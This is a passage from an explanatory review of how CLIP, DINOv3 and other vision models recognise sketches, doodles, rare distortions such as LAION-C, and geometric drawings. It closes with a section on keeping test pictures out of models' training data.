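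Training on sketches of other objects unexpectedly didn't help. Kempf and colleagues suspected that, because every training sketch showed one of 330 categories, the network had learned to treat any sketch as one of those, which is wrong for all 15 tested categories. To check, they replaced those sketches with ImageNet-Sketch drawings of objects that were not among the 345 possible answers, and accuracy rose from 28.1% to 36.9%. The network could evidently combine what it had learned about the sketch style with what it had learned about lions from other pictures, as long as the training didn't tie sketches to the wrong answers.

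This may explain why the 2023 pruning had so little effect. CLIP may have learned to recognise sketches of dogs from photographs of dogs and the remaining sketches of other things. Kempf and colleagues propose this explanation but say it needs further analysis. The pruning also removed images by similarity rather than by category, so some sketches of dogs may have stayed in the training set.

The doodle results are a reason not to treat "drawings" as one kind of picture. The network learned to recognise doodles when it was trained on doodles of the same categories, but training on doodles of 330 other categories left its accuracy on new ones close to chance. Removing all mention of style from the captions didn't help, so the captions weren't the cause. The network's most important units for doodles overlapped less with those for other styles, which suggests that it had learned a separate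 way of handling doodles. A web-scale model's good score on detailed sketches therefore doesn't guarantee that it can recognise much cruder ones.

Kempf and colleagues also replaced the ImageNet photographs with two larger sets of captioned web pictures. A model trained on one of these sets, CC12M, scored 48.3% on sketches before the team added any other style, and adding the other styles raised this only to 51.2%. CC12M already contains many sketches and clip-art pictures, and the team suggests that this variety is one reason adding more styles helped less.

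### Distortions that are rare on the web

CLIP's accuracy on renditions depends heavily on having seen renditions in training, but web-scale models may still correctly classify some kinds of pictures they were not trained on. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025), in *LAION-C*, tested this with six distortions that they expected to be rare even in web collections. They applied each at five strengths to photographs of 16 categories, which gave about 131,000 pictures. Nineteen people classified a sample in a laboratory. They saw each picture for 2.5 seconds, much longer than the 200 milliseconds used in the silhouette experiments, and could earn a bonus for accuracy. The team also tested 58 models.

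The last two columns of the table come from a separate test of one large vision transformer before and after training on more than 336,000 pictures with these distortions.

| Distortion | Best model against best person | Before training on distortions | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mosaic of small pictures in matching colours | Similar | 45.2% | 80.6% |
| Bent vertical lines that keep the original colours | Similar, people ahead at the highest strength | 51.2% | 93.6% |
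| Glitches that shift strips of the picture and its colours | Similar | 69.8% | 96.8% |
| Checkerboard of lighter and darker squares | Model far ahead | 88.2% | 97.8% |
| Overlapping geometric shapes | Model far ahead | 64.4% | 89.8% |
| Stickers, pieces of other images | Model far ahead | 24.6% | 67.4% |

At least one model therefore matched or beat the best person in most conditions. People still outperformed most of the models on the mosaics and glitches, so this doesn't mean that current models in general are better than people. The comparison also uses the best of 58 models and the best of 19 people separately for each condition, so no single model has to do well in all of them. Having more models than people also favours the models.

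Li and colleagues give three reasons to think that LAION-C's distortions are unfamiliar. They easily found examples of older test distortions, such as blur and noise, in LAION. Models did worse on the new distortions than on the older ones. LAION-C was also further from LAION than the older test was (about 70 versus about 40) on a standard measure of the distance between two sets of images. The low scores are the weakest of these reasons, because a distortion can be hard without being unfamiliar. The distances show only that LAION-C is more unusual than the older test, not that its distortions are absent from the web, where photographic mosaics, for instance, exist.

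Still, the results are good evidence that some models can recognise objects through distortions they have rarely seen in training. This suggests that not every success of a web-scale model comes from training on the same kind of picture. But such training makes a large difference, since training on the distortions raised the transformer's accuracy on the vertical lines by 42 points.

The results are weaker evidence about drawings, because none of the distortions turns a photograph into a drawing. Each preserves some of the photograph, such as its colours, undamaged patches of surface or part of the background. Li and colleagues suspect that models do well by switching among many such cues, probably including background pixels. A line drawing or silhouette removes nearly all of these cues. The models' mistakes matched people's only loosely, with error consistency between 0 and 0.4, about the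 same range as for older networks.

### Training method and data size in the geometric drawings

Pajot and colleagues came closer to testing the original question by having networks match geometric drawings to photographs. DINOv3 base, which learned from about 1.7 billion images without labels or captions, did best, ranking the correct drawing 2.2 out of 24 on average.

Captions can teach CLIP that a photograph and a cartoon both go with the word "fish". DINOv3 was trained without captions, so seeing cartoons of fish would not by itself have taught it to represent them similarly to photographs of fish. Some training images may have shown both side by side, as a page from a children's book might, but this connects them less directly than a shared caption does.

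The team used a regression to predict each network's average rank from its training-set size, number of weights, design and training method. To test how much each factor mattered, they shuffled its values among the networks and measured how much worse the predictions became. The share of variation that the regression explained fell by 0.78 when they shuffled the training method and by 0.14 when they shuffled training-set size. Networks trained with DINO tended to rank best, followed by those trained with CLIP and then those trained on category labels. In the team's two other tasks, which used abstract shapes instead of pictures of things, training-set size was by far the strongest factor.

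These figures can't show whether the training method or the amount of data matters more for drawings, because the two are correlated. Networks trained on category labels mostly had small training sets (a correlation of −0.69), and networks trained like CLIP mostly had large ones (0.50). A second analysis, which allowed each training method its own average rank, still found that networks with more data did better. As with Lonnqvist and colleagues' fragmented contours, only training the same network by different methods on the same pictures would separate the two factors.

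The size of a training set can also reflect how many similar drawings a model has seen. Pajot and colleagues point out that a larger set is more likely to include geometric figures, possibly some very close or identical to their test pictures, and that nobody can check 2 billion images by hand. They argue that the comparison with people is still meaningful because adults have also seen many such figures. That is a fair defence of comparing adults with trained networks, but it doesn't help establish whether a network could read such drawings without having seen any.

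### How to keep test pictures unseen

A tester can guard against a model having trained on the test pictures themselves or on other pictures in the same style. A private test set, such as Lonnqvist and colleagues' fragments before publication, protects only against the first, and only until someone publishes it. Testing a commercial model also usually means sending the pictures to the company's servers and trusting the company not to train on them.

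New pictures can also show whether a published set was in a model's training data. Suppose a model names 90% of 80 published silhouettes and 75% of 80 new ones that people find equally easy. A difference that large would seldom arise by chance and would suggest that the model had been trained on the published pictures. If the scores were 90% and 85%, chance could easily explain the difference. If the model named 90% of both sets, it probably didn't rely on memorised pictures, but it might still have been trained on many other silhouettes.

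Testers have to invent a style to be sure that models haven't trained on it. The distortions in LAION-C are one example, and the shapes filled with question marks in Biscione and colleagues' toolbox are closer to drawings. An invented style may be hard only because it destroys the information needed to recognise the object, so it needs to be tested on people too. Training a separate copy of a network on the new style, as was done for LAION-C, is a further check that enough information remains. That copy may learn shortcuts that no person would use, so its score doesn't measure how well the original model generalises. A stranger style is less likely to have been in any model's training data, but results on it also apply less to ordinary line drawings.

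Researchers can search an open training set for images that might affect a test. The similarity search from the 2023 study finds near-copies, and the software from the 2024 study estimates how many pictures of a given style there are. Both depend on which images the underlying network rates as similar. Even LAION-400M can't be inspected in full, because it is a list of links, and the 2023 team could download only 377 million of its 400 million images. To measure how much the pictures found by a search contributed to a score, researchers have to remove them and train again. The 2024 team trained about 28 small CLIP models, which took some 8,000 hours of processor time on A100 chips.

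Outside researchers have no access to the training pictures of GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5 and the other commercial models that score highest on Athreya and Malladi's silhouette test. The test's silhouettes come from the 2018 texture paper, so there have been years for them to enter training sets. Researchers cannot find out whether they did, how many other silhouettes the models were trained on, or whether captions named the objects in them. Testing with new silhouettes could rule out memorisation of particular pictures, but it would not show how much the models had been trained on silhouettes in general.
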